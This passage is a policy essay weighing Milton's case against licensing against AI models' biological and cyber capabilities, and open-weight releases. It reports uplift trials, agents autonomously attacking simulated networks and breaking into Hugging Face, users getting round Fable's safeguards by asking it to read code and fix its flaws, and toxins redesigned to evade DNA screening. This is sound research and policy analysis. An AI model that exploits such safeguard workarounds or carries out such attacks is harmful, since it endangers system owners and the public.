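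Participants received only safety training and, at the start, four hours of training in how to use a language model. They were told the goal of each task but had to work out the method themselves, including which materials to choose from a list that contained useless ones. Randomly chosen participants could use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the usual safety filters. The rest could use the web, with AI tools blocked. The staff who judged the samples did not know which group had produced them.

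The main measure was how many people completed all three central tasks (the cell culture, the DNA assembly and the virus). Four of the 77 people with models did (5.2 per cent), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6 per cent). The models' clearest benefit was in cell culture, where 68.8 per cent succeeded with them and 55.3 per cent without. Chance alone could produce a gap of that size slightly more than one time in twenty. The group with models also completed the cell culture about six days sooner, and for 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked, more of its members completed the step.

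So few people finished the hard tasks that the main comparison could have missed a real effect. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19 per cent without models and 40 per cent with them. At the rates they saw, the trial had only a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. They therefore devised a further analysis, after seeing the data, that pooled all five tasks. They estimated that models make success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. The models may not have helped, or may even have hindered people slightly, but they are unlikely to have tripled the chance of success.

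Virologists and forecasters overestimated both what a beginner can do in a laboratory and how much a model adds. Before the results came out, Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed 30 people with a strong record of forecasting, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists for *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*. According to Hong and colleagues, the forecasts were 12 per cent for the group without models and 27 per cent for the group with them.

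Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. Watching someone handle a flask of cells may teach more than reading about it. The models gave good step-by-step instructions for cell culture but often got DNA sequences and materials wrong, and a beginner could not easily spot the errors. Over the eight weeks, people with access to models lost some confidence in them, while people without access became more confident that a model would have helped.

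The trial may understate what an attacker could gain today, because the models date from mid-2025 and the participants could not study outside the sessions. It may also overstate the gain, because the researchers supplied the laboratory and materials, simplified some tasks and never asked anyone to combine the steps into one project. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI companies, helped fund the trial and had a seat on its advisory board. It had no authority over the design, and the researchers registered their main measure in advance, which leaves little room for a funder to shape the result.

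### Biology on a screen

Models do far better on written tests than the laboratory trial suggests. METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, points out that OpenAI's o3, which the trial's participants could use, had already outperformed 94 per cent of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties.

Novices also do much better with models when the whole task is on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 people difficult problems from eight sets of questions relevant to biological weapons, some of which took up to thirteen hours. People with models were 4.16 times as accurate as people with only the web, and the low end of the estimate was 2.63. On three of the four sets for which experts' scores were available, the novices with models beat the experts, who could use the web but no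 model. The experts had only 15 to 30 minutes a question, so their scores don't show what they could do with much more time.

Models working alone often scored higher than the novices who used them. Some people must have ignored good answers or never asked the right questions, and a more practised user would presumably benefit more. The participants used closed models with safeguards, yet 89.6 per cent reported little difficulty getting the information they needed. If that is typical, releasing the weights of an equally good model would add less to an attacker's power to do harm than it seems to, because the attacker could already get similar help from the company's servers. However, the company can improve the filters on its servers, which it can't do for copies of the weights it has already released.

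Models can also do some of the work themselves. *ABC-Bench* (Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues, 2026) tested agents, models that carry out a series of steps on a computer without waiting for instructions. All the agents beat the median expert at three tasks: programming a laboratory robot, designing DNA fragments for assembly, and getting an order past DNA suppliers' screening. In three follow-up experiments, programs written by an OpenAI model ran on a real robot and assembled the DNA correctly. For that step at least, someone who has the robot and the chemicals doesn't need manual laboratory skills.

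These results are consistent if models mostly supply knowledge and planning, and beginners in a laboratory mostly lack something else. But beginners may be the wrong people to test. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the evidence, suggests that people with basic university training in biology may gain more than novices because they ask more precise questions and can judge the answers. GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* argues that agents let more people use specialised biological design software and let experts test far more designs. A trained biologist who wanted to cause an epidemic would already have the skills that most of the participants in Boston lacked. Trained biologists are far fewer than beginners, and nobody has published a large laboratory trial of how much models help them.

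So in biology, the term "operational capability" fits what current models can do on a screen, where they can design, plan and diagnose faults well enough to put a novice ahead of some experts. It does not yet fit making a weapon. Unlike someone with Scanlon's recipe, a person with a language model still needs materials, equipment and laboratory skill, and no published trial has shown that a model lets beginners complete a sequence of laboratory work they could not complete without it. The best trial tested models that are now well over a year old, so it does not show that the models of December 2026 are harmless.

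Open models also supply part of this knowledge. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Z.ai released in June. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) reports that the model answered sensitive biological questions more often, and in more detail, than the American models in the comparison. CAISI did not check whether the answers were correct, so the test measured how readily the model answered more than how well it could answer.

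### Breaking into computers

A computer break-in happens entirely on computers, so an evaluator can give a model the whole task and see whether it succeeds. The result doesn't depend on whether a person has the manual skill to follow the model's instructions, as it would in laboratory work.

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) has built simulated company networks for this purpose. One, The Last Ones, has about twenty machines, and taking it over requires 32 steps. AISI estimates that a human expert would need roughly twenty hours. The model begins with access to one part of the network and has to do the rest without help.

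AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* found that Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, was a clear improvement on its predecessors. AISI reports that a later version completed one network, The Last Ones, in six of ten attempts, and a second, which no model had solved before, in three of ten. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed The Last Ones in three of ten attempts. In November 2025 AISI had estimated that models' cyber capabilities were doubling every eight months, and by February it had shortened that to 4.7 months. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack* reports that both new models were well ahead of even the faster estimate.

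These tests have no control group, so they do not measure uplift directly. They show what a model can do when a person does little more than tell it to start. For someone with no hacking skill, nearly all of that is uplift, because they would otherwise have failed or hired an expert. An expert mainly saves time and money. AISI paid roughly $85 for one long run with an earlier Anthropic model, much less than twenty hours of a specialist's work would cost, though the model did not finish the attack in a typical run.

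The simulated networks are easier to attack than many real ones because they have no defenders or security software, and a model isn't penalized for setting off alarms. The Decoder reports that AISI warned its results cannot show whether Mythos Preview would get into a well-defended system. AISI did say that the model could attack small, weakly defended company networks on its own once it had access.

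In July 2026, during a cybersecurity evaluation, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, which runs the main website for sharing open models. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* reports that Hugging Face used an open-weight model, GLM-5.2, to help defend itself. So agents can break into a real company with staff who respond, not only a simulated one. However, these agents belonged to a leading developer and ran on its computers, and one person with a downloaded model would have far fewer resources.

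Cyber evidence also depends less on developers than the evidence in biology, where companies have run or helped to fund many of the trials. A company may report alarming results to advertise how powerful its product is, or reassuring ones because it wants to release it. Two governments now run their own cyber tests, but they still rely partly on the companies, since only a closed model's developer can switch off its safeguards for testing.

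### A few months behind

Developers can limit who uses their most capable closed models. Anthropic and OpenAI require organisations to register before using the models that are best at finding and exploiting security flaws, and in June 2026 the US government was still debating how Anthropic should release two newer models, as Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) reported. Such limits keep a capability from attackers only until an open model reaches the same level, so the length of that delay is one of the most useful numbers in the dispute.

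Kimi K3, made by the Chinese company Moonshot AI, was one of the leading open models of 2026. The British and American institutes tested it in July, shortly before Moonshot was due to publish the weights. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that it reached step 17 on average in The Last Ones, a 32-step attack, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models. Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, and its safeguards did not stop it from trying.

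The two institutes also used ExploitBench, a set of 41 known flaws in the software that runs web programs inside the Chrome browser. A model earns credit for each stage it completes toward taking control of the target. The strongest models gained full control on about 20 of the 41 flaws, and Kimi K3 on none. *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, an evaluation by the security company Irregular, similarly reports that Kimi K3 solved nothing in the hardest set of problems, though it was much better than GLM-5.2 at sustaining a long attack.

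An evaluator can turn such scores into a delay by finding when a closed model first did as well. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compares GLM-5.2 and another Chinese open model, DeepSeek V4-Pro, with earlier closed ones. The delay was four or five months on short tasks, and GLM-5.2 was nearly seven months behind on the long simulated attacks. For most of 2025 the delay had been six to ten months. *Open-weight models*, a page of findings from the research group Epoch AI, gives a delay of six to seven months for Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3, in October 2026. Other estimates cover abilities of every kind. One of them, *How far behind are open models?*, compares scores on 17 sets of questions.

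| Who measured it | What they compared | How far open models trailed |
|---|---|---|
| AISI | Cyber, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro | 4 to 7 months |
| CAISI | Cyber, GLM-5.2 | About 4 months |
| Epoch AI | Cyber, GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |
| CAISI | Overall ability, GLM-5.2 | About 6 months |
| Epoch AI | Overall ability, best open models since January 2026 | 4 months on average |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Public tests | 4 to 6 months |
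| *How far behind are open models?* | Tests whose questions are private | 8 to 10 months |

The last two rows suggest that public tests overstate the abilities of open models. A developer can tune a model to public questions, or the questions can get into the training data by accident. Neither happens as easily with private questions. All these delays are measured from the closed model's public release, so they leave out the time when only its developer had it. Open models therefore trail the best unreleased models by more. AISI also cautions that its figures do not predict whether open models will repeat the sudden jump that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April.

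Even the longest of these estimates is under a year. Open models can also be cheap enough for an attacker with little money to try many times. AISI estimated that, at the developers' advertised prices, a long run that cost $85 with the closed models would cost about $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, although DeepSeek's model did not get as far.

In August, Z.ai announced that it would hold back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks while it tested and strengthened the safeguards, because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws (Axios, *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking*, 2026). *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that the company then published the weights after an evaluation with selected security firms. Epoch AI later found that the model could produce working attacks on six releases of Firefox, for roughly $1,000 each, before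 the fixes had reached users. Firefox's developers had already identified the flaws, so the model did not have to discover them.

Nathan Lambert, who writes the AI newsletter Interconnects, doubts that any of this amounts to a disaster. In the autumn of 2026 he argued that the world would have been "more or less fine" if Anthropic had accidentally released the weights of Mythos in April. He reasoned that GLM-5.3 had reached a similar level, and that more than a month after its release there was little public sign of new harm. Then, in October, a rush of critical security flaws came to light in widely used software. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) mostly stands by his argument but admits he is nervous about it. He points out that the Firefox attack works only on people who visit a website the attacker has prepared, and that finding a flaw is one of several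 stages in an attack.

Lambert's evidence is strong against predictions of immediate collapse but weaker against predictions of slower harm, because criminals need time to organise and companies do not always notice or announce a theft. He also accepts that the world faces an expensive change in how it maintains software. If open models are partly responsible, that cost is a harm even if nothing important ever stops working.

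For cyber attacks, the phrase "operational capability" describes the strongest current models almost literally. They can carry out long attacks on weakly defended networks themselves, and the person directing them need not understand each step. Open-weight models can do the same less reliably, and in 2026 they trailed the strongest models by months. The tests do not show that a lone attacker with downloaded weights could defeat a well-defended bank or hospital, and even a successful break-in usually means stolen data or a halted service, which is far less harmful than Scanlon's nerve gas. A licensing rule that treated biology and cyber alike would therefore combine a graver danger, which models have so far advanced mostly on paper, with a lesser one that they can already cause.

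## Does open use do the same good for capabilities as for ideas?

Someone can accept that released models give attackers real power and still want developers to release them. Milton admitted that books could be dangerous, but two of his arguments apply even to dangerous books. He thought that encountering error openly strengthens people's virtue and their grasp of the truth, and that nobody can sort the good from the bad beforehand. If both claims are true of capabilities, a government that keeps a dangerous model from the public may also deprive the public of its best means of protection.

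### From books to experiments

In *Why the future doesn't need us*, Bill Joy (2000), co-founder and chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, argued that genetics, nanotechnology and robotics would be harder to control than nuclear weapons. A nuclear bomb requires rare materials and closely guarded information, but with the new technologies, he wrote, "Knowledge alone will enable the use of them." An engineered organism can also multiply, whereas a bomb explodes only once. Joy concluded that defences would come too late or be as dangerous as the threat. He saw no realistic alternative to limiting the pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge, and wanted scientists to give up some lines of research altogether.

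The physicist Freeman Dyson debated Joy at the World Economic Forum in January 2001 and published his side two years later as *The Future Needs Us!* in The New York Review of Books. The organisers had asked him to take an extreme libertarian position to make the debate interesting, so he may have put his case more boldly than he otherwise would have. He agreed that biological knowledge could bring grave dangers, but opposed letting national or international authorities censor scientific inquiry.

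Dyson argued that Milton's Parliament had faced a danger as irreversible as those of biotechnology, which people often call unprecedented because nobody can call back a living creature once it is loose. The wars of the seventeenth century were partly about doctrine, and Dyson wrote that books in that century had "mangled bodies" as well as corrupting souls. Parliament was therefore reasonable to fear them, but Milton still said that the country must accept the risk. Dyson suggested reading *Areopagitica* with "experiment" in place of "book". He put most weight on the word "thereafter" in Milton's concession that the state may punish books as malefactors, because it means that the state may punish a book only after it has done some damage.

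*Weapons and Hope*, an editor's summary from the time in Issues in Science and Technology, adds a premise Dyson had defended elsewhere: nobody can predict early in a major scientific development how large the risks or benefits will be, so scientists should go ahead and deal with dangers as they emerge. In 2024 Ashutosh Jogalekar, a chemist who also writes about the history of science, applied Dyson's comparison to AI.

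Dyson was right that books can lead to deaths on a large scale, but they do so by convincing people that they ought to fight, like the theological tract in Scanlon's example. Milton's remedy works because someone persuaded to fight by one pamphlet may be dissuaded by another. An engineered microbe infects people who have never heard of the experiment, and nobody can argue them out of the infection. The closest thing the body has to Milton's trial is the immunity that some people gain by surviving a disease, and a vaccine is a safer way to gain it. Milton's argument therefore no longer offers a remedy for the danger when Dyson replaces "book" with "experiment".

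Moving from ideas to capabilities also changes who takes the risk. Milton's careful reader chooses to open a bad book and may end up wiser or worse for it, whereas people who live near a laboratory don't choose to risk an accident and learn nothing if one happens.

Dyson's own favourite example also fits poorly with Milton's argument. When biologists learned to splice genes, two of them called for a halt to all such experiments. Researchers around the world stopped for ten months while two international conferences wrote guidelines that matched the precautions to the risk of each experiment and forbade the most dangerous ones. Dyson called this "a shining example of responsible citizenship". He also praised the 1972 convention that bans biological weapons. He could fairly say that neither amounts to censorship, because the biologists restrained themselves and the convention bans weapons,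 not knowledge. But he was glad that nobody did the worst experiments, and did not want them to go ahead and face justice "thereafter".

The gene-splicing guidelines are also evidence that research can be roughly sorted by risk in advance. They divided experiments by risk before anyone had done most of them, and Dyson credits them with 25 years without a serious health hazard. The sorting may not have been done well, since many of the rules were later relaxed, which suggests that some of the work was safer than feared. Still, biology flourished under the guidelines.

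### Repair in place of refutation

Milton wanted bad books in the open so that people could refute them. People can't refute a cyberattack, but they can repair the software flaw that allowed it, and to do that they have to find the flaw just as an attacker does. Security researchers usually also write a "proof of concept", a small program that exploits the flaw to show that it is real. Without one, the people responsible for the software may not believe the report, or may not be able to tell whether their repair works.

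Security experts made this case publicly in June 2026, after a government order led Anthropic to suspend two new models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Alex Stamos, a former head of security at Facebook, organised an open letter asking the government to lift the order. SC Media counted 126 signatories, including many company security chiefs, and the total later approached 150. The government was worried that users could get round Fable's safeguards by asking the model to read a program's code and fix its flaws. The signatories replied that this was ordinary code review, not an offensive capability. They said that several other models could do it, including an open-weight one from China, and that programmers needed AI to fix new code and decades of old code before their adversaries found the flaws.

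According to Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026), people who knew about the problem said it let Fable write proofs of concept. Stamos feared that the government had set a precedent against American models doing any defensive research.

Some people in security criticised the letter. Zack Korman, co-founder of a security start-up, said that its statements contradicted each other. He had a point, because the letter called the models "quite good" at finding and exploiting flaws but "not uniquely good". Defenders lose little when these two models disappear if others are about as good, and if defenders badly need these two, attackers presumably want them too. Stamos's worry about precedent partly answers this, because developers who fear punishment might weaken every future model. Korman also pointed out that most defenders could not use Mythos anyway, since Anthropic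 gave it only to selected organisations.

### The PHP flaws of October 2026

Four months later, a much larger case tested the claim that tools for attack also help fix flaws. PHP, a programming language, runs an estimated 70 per cent of websites. On 21 October its developers released fixes for two critical flaws, which became known as PHP2Shell. Under certain conditions, either flaw could let a stranger run commands on a server without logging in.

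The PHP Foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026) traces the first signs of the problem to 2024, when a developer fixing something else noticed that PHP could corrupt its own memory if it ran out of space at the wrong moment. The security team thought an attack might be possible but could not find one. Each repair it considered had a serious drawback, such as breaking existing software, and because the team decided by consensus, work stopped and started for months. The Foundation calls the delay a structural failure.

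On 11 August 2026 a researcher at the security firm Calif reported a working attack. He had used an OpenAI model. OpenAI independently reported the same underlying fault that day. From then on the repair was the Foundation's top priority, and people eventually worked on it through weekends and around the clock. Pearlman (2026) reports in *PHP2Shell* that the repair required changes to about 200 files and more than 10,000 lines of new code.

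This case fits Milton's argument far better than a microbe does. For two years the developers had correctly suspected the danger but done little about it, like the believer who is right about doctrine but cannot say why. They acted when somebody showed them the attack. They would have learned nothing new from a model that could describe the danger only in general terms.

But the encounter that did this good took place in private. A small group kept the secret for about ten weeks and planned to publish the repair on 22 October. *PHP2Shell* (Popular AI, 2026) describes the events that disrupted this plan. On 20 October the flaws' reference numbers began to circulate, and PHP moved the release forward by a day. Calif then posted a video of its attack by mistake. On the morning of the release another company, Chainguard, published repaired software more than six hours early, so anyone could begin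 to work out what had changed by comparing it with the old version.

Refuting a heresy carries less risk of this kind, because a pamphlet that repeats the heresy also gives readers the answer to it. A published repair shows attackers where the hole is before most owners have closed it. InfoQ's *PHP Patches Two Critical RCE Flaws That Were Already Under Attack* (2026) reports that website operators spent the day working out whether they used PHP, where to get the repair and how to confirm they had it. Some government agencies and media organisations took their sites offline as a precaution.

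At least one attacker seems to have known about the flaws before the first leak. Three days before it, on 17 October, Amazon's decoy servers recorded what looked like an attempt to use the flaws. Amazon does not know how the attacker learned of them, or whether the attempt would have worked on a real server.

Reports differ on how much damage followed. Alspach (2026), in *5 Things To Know About ‘Critical’ PHP Vulnerabilities Exploitation*, described attempts to exploit the flaws on the day of the release but gave no reliable count of victims. Later in October, SC Media UK reported that attackers had succeeded against a researcher's deliberately vulnerable decoys, but that there was no sign of mass exploitation. In November, Slashdot's *PHP Readies Critical Security Updates to Patch Another RCE Flaw* (2026) called the flaws "widely exploited", while in December Irei (2026), in *PHP2Shell postmortem*,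 was still asking whether the profession had overreacted. The repair probably came in time for most of the web, but it was incomplete. Arghire (2026), in *PHP Patches Seven Critical RCE Vulnerabilities*, reports that the developers fixed seven more critical flaws in November, one of which their October repair had left partly open.

The next race may be harder to win, because models have so far sped up finding flaws more than fixing them. The PHP Foundation says that AI helps it check reports and group those with the same cause, but that a person makes every decision and works on every repair. Between the start of July and mid-October, its security team published 15 flaws and worked through more than 100 reports that were invalid, duplicated or impossible to reproduce. *How the PHP Security Team Handles Your Reports* (Daubois, 2026) describes the team as a small group of volunteers and contractors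 with limited time. If a new model doubles the number of flaws that anyone can find, the maintainers have to deal with all of them, while an attacker needs only one. Models may soon write more of the repairs, and the security firm Wiz has already used them to test the PHP ones, but someone must still install each repair on millions of servers.

So the claim that open encounter does good holds for software as long as repair keeps up with discovery. Many defenders needed to use capable models for this work, but no developer had to publish the weights. Calif and Wiz worked with OpenAI and Google models that run on the developers' own servers. The PHP Foundation also depends on access that developers grant. Its *One Month of Ecosystem Security Engineering* (2026) describes using models' extended "Cyber" capabilities to find flaws and supply fixes.

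A supporter of open weights can reply that access through servers is unreliable. In June every customer lost access to Fable and Mythos at once, including those using them to fix software, and no government could have cut them off from a model they had already downloaded. Some organisations also cannot send their code to a foreign company, or would not pass a developer's checks. When agents broke into Hugging Face in July, the company used an open-weight model to defend itself. An open-weight release is dangerous mainly because it cannot be undone, but this also guarantees that defenders keep their access. How much that guarantee is worth depends on how good the released models already are. Both hospitals and thieves gain less from this autumn's model if they can already download last spring's.

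### Where defence takes years

In July 2026, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, answered a group of technology companies that had written in support of open-weight models. He agreed that open weights strengthen competition and give customers more control, and said that Anthropic had never asked for a ban. But he rejected their claim that broad access to capabilities necessarily helps defenders more than attackers, because biology has no equivalent of a software update. He worries that a sufficiently capable model could help someone use widely available materials to quickly turn a virus into a weapon that could start a pandemic. Defence against such a virus would take years even in the best case.

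Amodei's example is Operation Warp Speed, the American programme for producing covid vaccines. Moderna finished designing its vaccine within days of seeing the virus's genetic sequence in January 2020. American regulators authorised the first covid vaccines in December, after large trials, and people in many poorer countries waited much longer for a dose. Scientists developed the vaccines faster than Amodei's "multi-year" suggests, but making and delivering them took years. A model that speeds up design would save time on the step that was already quickest. It could not shorten the weeks researchers must wait to see whether a vaccine protects volunteers, though it might help them choose better candidates to test.

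Amodei says only that models "may" be able to do this. The best laboratory trial so far, which used models from mid-2025, found no clear evidence that they help novices complete the hardest steps. Growing, testing and spreading a virus also takes time. Present models may therefore lack the capability Amodei describes, and his argument would be a poor reason to withhold a model without it.

Defenders also do not have to wait for an outbreak. Cleaner indoor air and stocks of good masks work against new viruses, and companies that make DNA can screen customers' orders. These defences need money and political will more than they need a model, so releasing one would do little to bring them about. But in one case, biologists did something close to a software repair. In *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* (2025), Wittmann and colleagues used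 AI tools to redesign toxins so that DNA companies' screening software would miss many of them. They told the companies, helped to improve the software, and only then published, withholding the riskiest details. The improved software caught most of the redesigned toxins, though not all. As with PHP, the people who made the attack helped to fix the defence before the public knew.

That repair worked because the weak point was software. Nobody could update eight billion people's immune systems as quickly. If a model could take a person most of the way to making a pandemic virus, people would learn a great deal from the first outbreak, but Milton did not have that kind of trial in mind. The claim that open encounter does good fails for such a model. It still holds for most biological knowledge, including much that sounds alarming, such as the bird flu mutations that public health laboratories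 needed to recognise.

Anthropic sells access to closed models and competes with open ones, so Amodei has an interest in this dispute, though he says that protecting the business was never his aim. He wants developers to test all sufficiently capable models before release and use the results to judge whether attack or defence benefits more. Tests would settle only part of the disagreement. A laboratory can measure how much a model helps a would-be attacker, but no test lasting a few months can show what thousands of vaccine researchers would have done with the same model over ten years. A decision based on tests alone would therefore tend to count the harm more fully than the good.

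### Separating good uses from bad ones

Milton argued that the same material serves virtue and vice, so nobody can remove only one of them. This is close to literally true in computer security. The request that alarmed the government in June was to read some code and fix what was wrong with it. Katie Moussouris, who runs the security firm Luta Security and had seen the findings, said that any fix to the model would make it less useful to defenders. A model has to recognise a flaw before it can repair it. Later stages of an attack are easier to separate from defensive work. Hired testers, like attackers, move through a company's network from machine to machine, but far fewer people need help with that than with faulty code.

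Dangerous biology has turned out to be easier to remove, at least in part. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues filtered it out of the data before training. They used a list of keywords to find documents that might contain it, then a small classifier to choose which of those to drop. The models they trained on the remaining data, each with 6.9 billion weights, did much worse on questions about dangerous biology than a model trained on everything, and about as well on unrelated tests. The filtering increased the amount of computing by less than 1 per cent.

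The researchers then tried to put the knowledge back, as a determined attacker would. The filtered models resisted 10,000 training steps on 300 million tokens of text about biological threats, more than ten times the resistance of existing methods, which teach a finished model to refuse or try to make it forget. This matters most for open weights, because someone who downloads a model can easily train away its refusals but needs the right texts and a lot of computing power to restore missing knowledge.

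The study tested fairly small models, and knowing facts is only part of carrying out a task. The filtered models could still use dangerous information when someone supplied it, for instance through a search tool. OpenAI also filtered dangerous biology out of the training data for gpt-oss. Even so, the versions it later deliberately trained to be dangerous, which could search the web, were perhaps slightly better at biology than other open models. A more capable model may also work out information that was filtered from its training data. And a virologist who needs that information will find the filtered model less helpful, even if its average score on general tests has hardly changed.

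Filtering of this kind probably would not work for computer security. A model can learn to attack software from ordinary material on writing and debugging it, and removing all that material would leave a model that cannot program. In biology, by contrast, filtering could remove specialised writing about dangerous pathogens that most users will never miss. Amodei also points to research by Anthropic and the company AE Studio on "modular training", which he thinks may make open-weight models safer.

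These results count against Milton's claim that removing the bad always removes as much of the good. But they depend on knowing in advance what to filter out, which is possible for pathogens and was impossible for the heresies that later turned out to be true. Filtering would also work on political opinions, and a government that ordered developers to filter those would be doing what Milton feared.

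Developers can also leave the knowledge in the model and restrict who can get it. Anthropic did this in June when it released Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to selected defenders. SC Media describes Fable as having the capabilities of the company's Mythos models, with safeguards against misuse in cyber attacks. Alger (2026) explains in *Security Experts Discuss the Claude Fable 5 Launch* that Fable passes certain questions to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, Anthropic's November announcement of the next versions, states that both names refer to the same underlying model and that organisations working in cyber security or biomedical research can apply for the less restricted version.

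Milton compared books to the ingredients of medicines and doubted that any licenser could keep books from people without the skill to use them. Pharmacists do keep some drugs from such people, and the two forms of Claude work in much the same way. Anthropic has to decide who is asking and what for, rather than whether knowledge of software flaws is good or bad. Deciding who is asking and why is easier in some cases and no easier in others. A bank's security team can prove who it is, but a talented student working alone may have no way to do so, and a criminal can pretend to be such a student.

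The sorting is also imperfect. Somebody found a way round Fable's safeguards within days of its release, and Anthropic says that no developer can yet make a model fully resistant to such tricks. It aims instead to ensure that they work only narrowly or take a lot of resources. Such failures are tolerable when the developer can fix them afterwards. An open-weight release doesn't give the developer that control, since everyone gets the same file and can remove any restrictions it carries. A developer could still publish a filtered model and keep the complete one on its servers for people who qualify, though this would suit biology better than software.

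Milton argued for leaving books alone because the good in them could not be separated from the bad, but that kind of mixture does not always justify leaving a technology alone. Joy also thought that the technologies he feared could not be divided neatly into commercial and military uses. He expected this to make it harder to enforce a decision to give up the most dangerous ones, but he still wanted people to give them up. Whether to restrict a particular model depends on how much good and harm it could do, and on whether anyone can undo the harm. Wide access makes sense for models that find software flaws, because defenders can use the same tools and most damage is repairable, but not for a model that could help someone start a pandemic. The dangerous part of biology is also the part that developers can most nearly remove, so a rule against releasing it would deprive the public of less than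 a rule against models that find flaws in code.

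## Who would decide, and by what standard

If a rule restricts models that can help start a pandemic but allows those that only find software flaws, someone has to decide which models belong in each group. Milton and Locke thought nobody was fit to hold that kind of power. Milton distrusted the men who would take the job, and Locke didn't trust any official to apply a statute's vague wording. Both objections concern the officials, so they apply to licensing operational capabilities as well as opinions. An official with the power to block a model because it might help a terrorist can also use that power against a developer who has annoyed the president.

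Taken literally, the claim that nobody is fit to license would also rule out licensing medicines and airliners, as governments now do, and few of Milton's admirers would want to fly in an uninspected aircraft. Aircraft inspectors sometimes make terrible mistakes, but they work from published requirements, and a manufacturer that fails can find out why. The claim is more plausible about officials who publish no requirements and give no reasons. The US government came much closer to acting that way in its treatment of two AI models in June 2026.

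### Eighteen days in June

Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June, offering Fable to the public and Mythos, which has fewer safeguards, to selected organisations. A week earlier, the White House had issued an executive order creating a voluntary way for developers to work with the government on releasing their most capable models.

On 12 June Howard Lutnick, the Commerce Secretary, signed a letter to Anthropic. According to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), Anthropic now needed a licence before it gave any foreign person access to either model, wherever that person was, and this included its own foreign employees in the United States. Officials call this an "is informed" letter. Commerce uses such letters to tell one company, in confidence, that a particular kind of transaction needs a licence, and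 had often used them to control chip sales to particular Chinese buyers.

Anthropic had no reliable way to check every user's nationality at short notice, so it switched off both models for everyone the same day. Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed the department had sent the letter. The government did not publish the letter, but Bloomberg did on 16 June.

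Lutnick relied on two legal grounds. One lets the department put interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security. The other lets it require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that something will reach the military intelligence services of countries such as China and Russia. He did not say what those services might do with the models, but press reports gave some of the reasons for concern. Baran (2026) writes in *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* that Amazon executives and reviewers at the NSA had raised concerns about ways round the safeguards. Someone who got past them might use the full model to find unknown flaws and write working attacks.

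Anthropic replied that it had seen only one narrow technique, a request to read code and fix its flaws. It said the flaws found this way were minor and already public, and it called the order disproportionate.

On 26 June Lutnick sent a second letter allowing "certain trusted partners" and their foreign employees to use Mythos, along with Anthropic's own foreign employees, but Fable remained unavailable. On 30 June he withdrew the licence requirement for both models, and Anthropic began restoring Fable the next day. Baran reports that Lutnick cited Anthropic's commitments to look for and report security risks, disclose malicious use of the two models, and work with the government on releasing its current and future models. Commerce kept the right to reimpose the requirement if Anthropic broke these commitments or circumstances changed.

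### Is a prompt an export?

If a company shows controlled technology or source code to a foreigner inside the United States, American export rules treat this as an export to that person's home country. The Commerce Department could therefore make a reasonable case for controlling who sees the weights of a powerful model. But Fable's users only send questions and get answers, and never see its weights. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* calls it "a considerable stretch" to treat that exchange as a release of the model's technology.

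Commerce had taken the opposite view for years. In advisory opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014, it told companies that using software remotely on someone else's servers was not an export unless technology or source code was transferred. The opinions were still on its website in June. Congress was also considering a bill, the Remote Access Security Act, to give the department power over remote access. Mayer Brown takes the bill as a sign that the department did not already have that power, though legislators sometimes pass a law only to remove doubt.

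The department's best answer would probably have been distillation, which means training one model on another's answers to a huge number of questions. Anthropic has accused foreign laboratories of doing this. If users can copy a model's abilities this way, access does give away some of the technology. The Harvard Law Review essay responds by comparing this to object code. Engineers can sometimes work back from object code to source code, slowly and imperfectly, but the rules do not treat giving object code to a foreigner in the United States as an export.

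The military intelligence ground had a different weakness. That rule covers particular countries, but the letter applied to every foreign person in the world. Mayer Brown accepts that facts in the public record supported a worry about foreign military intelligence, given what the models could reportedly do, but it knows of no precedent for basing a worldwide requirement on that worry.

No court has settled these questions, although one had the chance. On 23 June Legion LegalTech, a San Jose company that makes drafting software for lawyers, sued the US government in Washington. The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026) reports that Legion is American but that some of its programmers are Canadians working from Canada. The company had been able to use Fable for three days, according to Thubron's *A legal tech startup is suing the US government*.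 Legion argued that the order went beyond the export control statute, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026), and asked the judge to set it aside.

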